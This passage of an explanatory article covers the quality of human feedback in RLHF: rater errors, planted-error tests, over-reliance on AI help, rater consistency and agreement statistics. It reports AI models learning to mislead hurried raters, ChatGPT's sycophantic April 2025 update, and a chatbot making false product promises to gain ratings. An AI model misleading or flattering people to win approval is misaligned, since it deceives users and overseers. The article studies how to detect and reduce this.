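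Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two story setups with the full text, a newer language model and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stagnated. The rerun does not show that the missing text alone caused the original result. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the reward no longer rose in ways that hurt accuracy. They also did not repeat the study with human raters.

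The original human results are still good evidence that hurried people accept polished wrong answers, but weak evidence about how often normal RLHF produces them. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their rerun also suggests giving judges, whether human or automated, the source text, because without it they can reward an answer only for sounding right.

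### Approval before the consequences

Users who rate an answer as soon as they have read it don't yet know what will happen if they act on it. This was part of the problem with the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, which added users' thumbs ratings to the reward. OpenAI had a sensible reason to use them, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because when ChatGPT endorses an impulsive plan, the user can approve of the answer long before finding out how the plan turns out.

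The user tests before launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI looked at users' thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the new version, all of which mostly measure whether users like the model now. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no specific launch test for it, and some of its expert testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

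OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when user tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The update also changed other things, such as the use of memory and fresher data, so we cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

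Experiments give clearer evidence that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version tended to endorse what they had done, and the other did not. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, which shows that an answer can earn a better rating from the person whose judgement it distorts.

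Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

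Asking users for feedback later can only correct mistakes that they eventually discover. Some users who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude regretted it and told Claude so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed went on believing them.

When an outcome is easy to check, a developer can simulate it instead of waiting for it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. If a judge rates the conversation straight away, a false promise can earn a high rating. In the alternative, a simulation first works out what the customer buys and whether it meets the requirement, and the judge sees that result before rating the conversation. A false promise then no longer helps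 the chatbot's rating, because claiming that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change whether it does.

They then tested the resulting chatbots with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on instant ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on simulated outcomes 3.69. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement, they lowered the first chatbot's rating to 2.65 but kept the second's about the same, at 3.71. The researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product. The regret rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

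A language model played both the customer and the judge during training, and people took part only in the final test. Shopping is also a favourable case, because the customer's requirement is clear and the result comes quickly. It may take years to learn whether advice to leave a job was good or bad, and many other events will affect the outcome. By then, the developer will have replaced the model that gave the advice.

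### Testing raters with planted errors

A developer can measure whether a remedy helps by giving raters answers whose faults it already knows. Suppose specialists check 100 answers, leave 80 correct and add a factual error to each of the other 20. A rater looks for errors without sources, then judges a second, similar set with sources.

| | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors flagged | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
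| Sound answers flagged | 8 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Hit rate | 10 / 20 = 50% | 17 / 20 = 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 8 / 80 = 10% | 6 / 80 = 7.5% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 82% | 91% |

The hit rate is the share of errors that the rater catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that she flags. A developer needs both to tell whether the sources improved her judgement or only made her more suspicious. More suspicion alone would have raised both rates, but her false-alarm rate fell slightly, so the sources helped her tell good answers from bad ones. Overall accuracy is less useful, because a rater who never flagged anything would score 80%, almost as much as this rater scored without sources.

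Twenty errors are enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. A rater who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch between 6 and 14 of 20 in about 96% of tests. The developer should also consider how common errors are in real work. If only 20 of 1,000 answers contain one, the rater with sources would still catch about 17, but would also flag about 74 of the 980 sound answers. About four in five flags would be false alarms, so someone should check each flag before it affects training.

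Planted errors also need to resemble the ones that models make. In earlier research, a detector that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried such a detector on the errors of models trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. People may likewise find hand-made errors easier to spot, so a good test should include real errors that earlier raters missed.

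### Experts, time and sources

Experts are the obvious remedy when raters lack subject knowledge, but they cost more, and a developer needs different experts for medicine, law and programming. Experts also can't settle differences of value, as the mental-health specialists with conflicting clinical philosophies show.

More time helps if the rater can use it to check something. Wen and colleagues used story questions whose correct answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. Raters who had three minutes accepted over 40% of the wrong answers even before RLHF. The comparison is rough, because the untimed people answered the questions themselves instead of judging a model's argument. On the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540) and tried slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. Better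 tests would probably have helped them more than extra time.

The most direct evidence is for giving raters sources. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online raters to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. They had built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotes, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a level of confidence. For 280 difficult sentences, on which the fact-checker had low confidence, they compared ways of sharing its work with raters. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with the search results and selected quotes. No other form of help made a statistically reliable difference.

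### Help from AI and the risk of over-reliance

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did not help more because raters over-relied on the AI, trusting it when it was wrong. Raters who saw the complete output were right about 84% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did worse than raters who had no help. Quotes and search results alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and left it roughly unchanged when the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

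Jain and colleagues also divided the work between people and the AI. Over all 1,918 sentences in their test, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 difficult sentences, about 15% of the total, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters with access to the quotes was right 84.5% of the time. Giving these sentences to people raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone.

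Later studies have found it hard to repeat this success on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The best division of labour between them was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. On questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions where the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

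Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller parts and asking people about the parts on which the AI was unsure. This helped with facts and long documents but not with detecting deception. They suspect that the AI split the conversations by topic, so nobody directly considered whether the speaker was being deceptive.

The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety tasks such as spotting deception, bias and unsafe plans by AI agents. Majority votes of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters and the model often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would be right 78.0% of the time.

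Shi and colleagues then gave raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from simply following the AI. Even so, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right. Per 100 questions, raters corrected about 5.6 fewer of Sonnet's errors and gave about 4.8 more correct answers where Sonnet was already right. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.7%, but they became much less useful as a check on the AI.

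Using Google's Gemini to divide each task into parts had a similar effect. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help also made raters worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. Raters were correct 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish that the help caused the differences. Their assistants also could not search the web, so they could not offer raters the kind of evidence that worked for Jain and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that it is better to give raters material they can check than answers to accept, though nobody has yet compared the two on the same safety tasks.

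AI critiques, which point out possible faults without necessarily giving a verdict, fall in between. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier work CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for mistakes in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. When Jain and colleagues themselves showed raters two opposing AI arguments about a sentence, the raters did not over-rely on either, but they did not become more accurate. Raters could also record a verdict before they see the AI's advice, which reduced over-reliance in earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite.

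Help that works at first may also stop working. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who now had more practice, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotes no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. A developer that uses AI help should therefore repeat its planted-error tests as its raters gain experience, and report separately how they do on the questions the AI gets wrong.

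## Testing whether raters agree with themselves

Developers can use planted errors to test raters only when the right answer is known. When raters judge tone, taste or values, developers can still check whether a rater gives the same verdict when shown the same response again.

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and such an answer is called a non-attitude. Psychologists later described a milder case, the constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

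Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the data used to train reward models contains both kinds of answers. They want developers to look for both before deciding how to combine raters' judgements.

### Six tests

| Test | What the developer does | How a rater might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Shows the same item again later | She prefers poem A on Monday and poem B on Friday |
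| Rewording | Changes the wording but not the meaning | She calls an answer helpful, then denies that it assists the user |
| Order | Swaps the positions of two answers | She picks the left-hand answer both times |
| Format | Collects scores as well as direct choices | She scores A above B, then chooses B |
| Cycles | Collects choices between every pair in a set | She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
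| Related cases | Asks about cases that differ in a known way | She rates a mild description of cruelty as worse than a graphic one |

No single test is enough. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer gets a perfect score when comparisons are repeated unchanged but fails every test that swaps the answers' positions, so a developer should swap the positions in some of its repeats.

The cycle test is easy to pass by luck. Three answers make three pairs, which a rater can decide in eight ways. Only two of those are cycles, so someone who tossed a coin for every pair would avoid a cycle 75% of the time. A cycle can also come from sensible judgements, if the rater prefers A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant something else, can pass all six tests.

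### Reading the result of a repeat test

Suppose a rater sees 50 pairs of answers twice, a week apart, and chooses one answer from each pair both times. Her choice changes on 10 of the pairs, or 20%.

One explanation is that she is firm about some pairs and guesses on the rest. Her firm choices always match. When she guesses, her second choice matches her first half the time by luck, so only half of the guessed pairs show up as mismatches:

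share of mismatches = share guessed / 2

If a rater's two answers differ on 20% of 50 repeated pairs, she is guessing on about 40% of them, or 20 pairs. Ten of those guesses produced mismatches and the other ten matched by luck.

Fifty pairs are a small sample. The standard error of the 80% match rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. Her long-run match rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%, and the share of guesses from 18% to 62%.

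The estimate also depends on the assumption that raters contradict themselves because they guess. A rater who never guesses but has a little doubt about every pair, and picks the answer she favours 89% of the time, would also match herself on about 80% of pairs (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). The Bradley–Terry model describes people this way, and 89% corresponds to a lead of about two points. So a rater who behaves exactly as the developer's formula assumes can contradict herself on a fifth of repeats.

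The difference matters because a developer would want to drop the first rater's guesses but keep all of the second rater's choices. The developer has to show each pair at least four times to tell the two raters apart. With four showings, the part-time guesser would choose each answer twice on 15% of pairs, and the mildly doubtful rater would do so on only 6%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A three times out of four may have a weak preference that is worth training on. They are concerned about choices that have no preference behind them, or that follow the wording or the position of the answers.

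As a cheap routine check, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify only the most inconsistent raters. If a rater matches her earlier answers on 80% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Pooling 500 repeats from many raters reduces it to about 3.5 points, so the check is more useful for finding which kinds of question produce unstable answers than for deciding which rater to dismiss.

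Few published studies have had raters judge the same chatbot answers twice, and these are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

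| First verdict | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The guessing formula doesn't apply directly to these figures, because people could also answer "about the same". Some mismatches will be people who moved from a slight preference to none. With only ten people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences and built their reward model on the 291 strong ones. If the gap is real, developers who reduce each rating to a binary signal lose useful information about which choices raters would repeat.

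Their model predicted 72.8% of the strong choices, and the researchers compare this with the 73.9% that people repeated. However, a model can predict a rater's choices more often than she repeats them. The mildly doubtful rater makes the same choice twice on 80% of pairs, but a model that always picked her favourite would predict 89% of her choices.

### Scores against direct choices

Some inconsistency appears only when a developer changes the format of the feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected people's scores for single answers, from 1 to 7, and their choices between pairs of the same answers. They then turned the scores into choices, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. The two methods gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs.

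Most of these differences are mild. In 27.5% of pairs, the scores tied but the direct choice had a winner, and in 17.5% the scores had a winner but the direct choice was a tie. Tied scores are likely when about 80% of answers score above 4 on a seven-point scale. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

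The scores and the choices also came from different workers, so the study mixes self-contradiction with disagreement between people. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave both kinds of judgement on about 42,000 pairs, which allows a cleaner test of self-consistency. Its scores and choices differed in 58% of pairs and had opposite winners in about 9%.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks directly with a reference model's answers, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's won 39.2%. When people instead scored each answer separately, the score-trained model's picks did very slightly better. A developer who tests a model with the same feedback format used to train it may therefore overestimate its quality.

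### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). It contains conversations between about 1,400 people around the world and 21 language models, and the score each person gave each reply.

Ghafouri and colleagues called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This threshold is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a rater's own scores, so it should exclude most ordinary variation. In 44 cases, a rater had given inconsistent scores to an identical reply from the same model to the same message. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

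| Type | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
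| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: a real view, here not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The role-model case is an example of a constructed preference. A rater can see the neutral reply as balanced or evasive, and her score depends on how it strikes her at the time.

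Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the table can't show how common any of the four types is in PRISM as a whole. In a wider set of 683 pairs of ratings on near-identical prompts, 136 pairs (19.9%) were at least 15 points apart. But the pairs were matched only by prompt, and just 65 of the 136 involved the same reply; a rater who scores two different replies differently has not contradicted herself.

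The researchers also assigned the types themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, a result that question almost guarantees. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, so this part of the study offers little support for their claim that such failures are common in judgements about values.

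The conflicting "Hello" scores may reflect how raters compared the replies on each screen. PRISM's raters saw up to four models' replies to their opening message side by side, and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that showed no numbers. A rater who used the slider to compare replies might give "Hi there!" 100 when it was the best of four and 10 when it was the worst. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings. A reward model fitted to the raw scores would still have three incompatible targets for one greeting, but a model fitted to comparisons within each screen might have no conflict.

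### The same request in other words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. These gave them 673 pairs of ratings, 35.7% of which were at least 15 points apart.

That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers expected four of the seven pairs to get different scores. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked about pupils' personal details more broadly. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 large differences came from raters who had scored the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers thought they should.

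The three pairs that they considered equivalent are more informative. A rater's two scores were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one pair, one prompt asks which degrees are most common among senior executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, and the other asks where its chief executive went to college. The questions differ, but both are harmless and raters scored both very low. In another pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, only one prompt asks for "detailed steps". The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group found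 one version worse, perhaps because of the wording or a difference in meaning that the researcher had missed.

The study also lacks a baseline. Some people would have changed their score by more than 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same. A second group that rated the same prompt twice, like the comparison group in the test for missing facts, would show how many people do this.

On the four pairs that should have differed, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version that dwelt on the cat's injuries. Those scores are hard to explain by the rater's values, but the rater may have entered one by mistake.

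### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but their detailed results support smaller effects.

The raters were split into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

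They repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a prompt as harmful if the majority scored it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these results (28 of 150), but no developer would filter in both directions at once. Li and colleagues had also built PluriHarms around prompts that divide people, so its majorities are often narrow and easy to overturn.

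A more basic problem is how Ghafouri and colleagues decided who was inconsistent. With no repeated prompts to go on, they grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same rater's scores

A low ratio means that a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But prompts on the same theme can vary widely in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about self-harm 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100. Another scores the same prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, because they range from a worried parent's question to a request for dangerous instructions. The variances are 6 and 800. If random groups of each rater's scores have an average variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.006 and 0.8. The second rater looks far less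 consistent, even if each rater would give every prompt the same score again a week later.

A rater who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter, and it weakens the conclusion that unstable judgement is biased towards permissiveness. A developer who used this filter could remove the raters who draw the finest distinctions.

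Recruiting different people would not help much either, since age, education, politics and the other traits in the dataset hardly predicted a rater's ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve one.

### When a changed answer is learning

A rater may also change her answer because she has thought about the question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered and the patients randomly placed on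 the left or right. The results cover 404 people who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the details were more evenly split. A simple repeat test would give higher figures, because it counts how often two answers to the same question differ. Somebody who departs from her usual choice 20% of the time will give different answers to two showings of the same pair 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), about as often as the ten people who rejudged chatbot answers after three days changed theirs. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of this, since everyone had passed the attention checks and the changes were concentrated in the hard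 cases.

Keswani and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each detail. The largest group, 153 people, had unstable answers and unstable weights. They continued to consider many details but kept changing how much each one counted. Another 147 people had stable answers and weights, and over time they increasingly relied on the detail that mattered most to them.

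This second pattern might be learning, if making the choices helped people discover what they cared about, or fatigue, if they started skipping details to finish sooner. A developer would want to follow the later choices if people were learning and the earlier ones if they were getting tired, but can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

A small neural network trained on each person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable group. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict a guess. But in three of four tests, the network also made more errors for the unstable group as more time passed after the session it was trained on. Pure guessing would be as hard to predict a day later as a week later, so these people's judgements were probably drifting.

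If raters judge the same item several times, a developer can see how each rater's answers change. Someone who chooses A, A, B, B, B has changed her answer once and kept the new one, while someone who chooses A, B, A, B, A has not settled on an answer. The developer can also show a rater her two answers and ask which one she stands by and why.

A rater's fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that they had a preference beforehand. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online raters chose between pairs of AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen answer with the rejected one. Some raters did not notice and gave reasons that fitted the answer they had just rejected. Others also reported nothing odd but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, as if they remembered part of it.

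### Whether correction discards real values

Developers who correct for unstable answers assume that there is a true preference underneath. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether such "true" values correspond to anything real, whether correction might remove valuable information, and whether a developer could abuse such correction to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

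The studies of kidneys and harmful prompts offer some support for these worries. People whose answers about kidneys were least stable tended to be those who considered the most details. In PluriHarms, keeping only the "consistent" raters made the average verdict stricter, so a developer who wanted a more cautious model could apply the same filter and describe it as quality control.

A developer can reduce this risk by fixing its rule for removing ratings before it sees how the removals would change the results, and by publishing the results with and without them. It can also base the rule on exact repeats instead of the spread of a rater's scores, and apply it to individual items instead of raters, because a rater who scores greetings at random may still have firm views about medical advice.

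When raters change their answers to hard moral questions, it may be best to keep those answers in the data. If most people change their minds about which of two patients should get the kidney, a reward model that scores the two choices almost equally represents them well. If the developer keeps only the raters who never changed their minds, the model will learn to be more confident than most people were.

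## Measuring agreement between raters

A rater can be consistent over time and still disagree with everyone else. To find out how much a set of ratings depends on who gave them, developers have two or more people judge the same items and calculate how closely they agree.

### Correcting for luck

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows two ways they could agree on 80 of them.

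| | Labels evenly split | Mostly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 40 | 80 |
| Both say unsafe | 40 | 0 |
| Only the first rater says unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater says unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for lucky matches:

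kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. In the first case, each rater calls half the answers safe, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. In the second case, each calls 90% safe, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11.

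The negative value reflects a real problem. Each rater flagged ten answers as unsafe, but they never flagged the same one. A developer who wants raters to find unsafe answers could not see this from the 80% agreement. Counting how many of one rater's "unsafe" labels the other rater matched would be clearer. That count is 40 of 50 in the first case and none of 10 in the second.

A low kappa is harder to interpret when one label is very rare, because it then depends on a handful of items. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three specialists checked labels that an AI system had produced. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because they judged nearly all the labels correct. The paper therefore also reports a version of kappa that adjusts for lopsided labels. With two labels, this version equals 2 × agreement − 1, so it would be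 0.6 in both columns of the table and hide the difference between them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting percentage agreement beside the corrected figures when safety labels are lopsided. It also helps to report how many times the raters matched on the rare label.

### Choosing a coefficient and a threshold

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

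alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two ratings in the whole dataset. For labels such as safe and unsafe, every mismatch counts as 1. In the two cases above, alpha is 0.60 and −0.11, almost the same as kappa. For scores, researchers usually square the difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. Weighted kappa can treat large differences in the same way.

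| Measure | Suitable data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any labels, for a first look | Ignores luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | Handles only two raters at a time |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scores | Handles only two raters at a time |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several raters, categories | Needs the same number of ratings for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, categories or scores, missing ratings | Harder to interpret |

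*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic scoring of students' answers, uses alpha because it allows for several raters and missing ratings. The paper warns that alpha is also sensitive to unevenly distributed labels.

Krippendorff suggested relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. When two labels are equally common, an alpha of 0.8 corresponds to 90% agreement and 0.667 to about 83%. These thresholds are conventions, and Krippendorff advised setting the standard according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. Other researchers are more lenient. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reports 79.2% agreement between human raters and an alpha of 0.585, which it describes as commonly regarded as decent. By Krippendorff's standard, that alpha is too low even for tentative conclusions.

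The right threshold also depends on how the developer will use the ratings. Training a reward model on 100,000 comparisons averages out much of the random disagreement, so a low alpha may be acceptable. A developer who uses 50 ratings to decide whether to launch a model needs a higher alpha. When raters disagree because their values differ, a developer could raise alpha by hiring people who think alike, but the ratings would then represent fewer views.

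### Pooling several raters

Even if single raters do not agree closely, their average may be reliable. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula that predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability of one rater, r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from something the raters see in common. The rest comes from each rater's individual tendencies and mistakes. If r is 0.4, 40% of the variation is common and 60% is individual. Averaging three raters leaves the common part at 40 but cuts the individual part to a third, or 20, so the reliability is 40 / 60 = 0.67. With six raters, the individual part falls to 10 and the reliability is 40 / 50 = 0.8. Further gains require many more raters, and reaching 0.9 would take 14.

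The formula counts everything the raters have in common as signal. If they all favour long answers, averaging more of them will remove their individual quirks but keep their shared bias. The formula also assumes that their errors are independent, which stops being true once they discuss the items.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on training a model to write summaries, reports that single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and that taking the majority view of three raters raised this to 77%. If each rater had independently been right 72% of the time, the majority would have been right about 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). Shared errors may explain the gap, but the researchers were also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

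Pooling can also make an AI judge look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' replies to people seeking emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Two AI judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of the experts' ratings. The AI judges did not necessarily beat the experts on endorsing, because an average contains less individual noise than one expert's ratings and is easier to match.

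The most direct way to test a panel's reliability is to have a second panel grade the same items and compare the results. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid specialists to grade how well documents answered search queries, and averaged at least three grades per document. Grades from a second, independent panel correlated at 0.77 with these averages.

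### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A simple average gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. It works in four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater gives each label when the truth is "safe" and when it is "unsafe".
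3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one rater seems to be right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and both labels are equally common. The first rater calls an answer safe, and the other two call it unsafe. If the answer is safe, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is unsafe, the chance is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the answer is safe is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%, even though two of the three raters called it unsafe.

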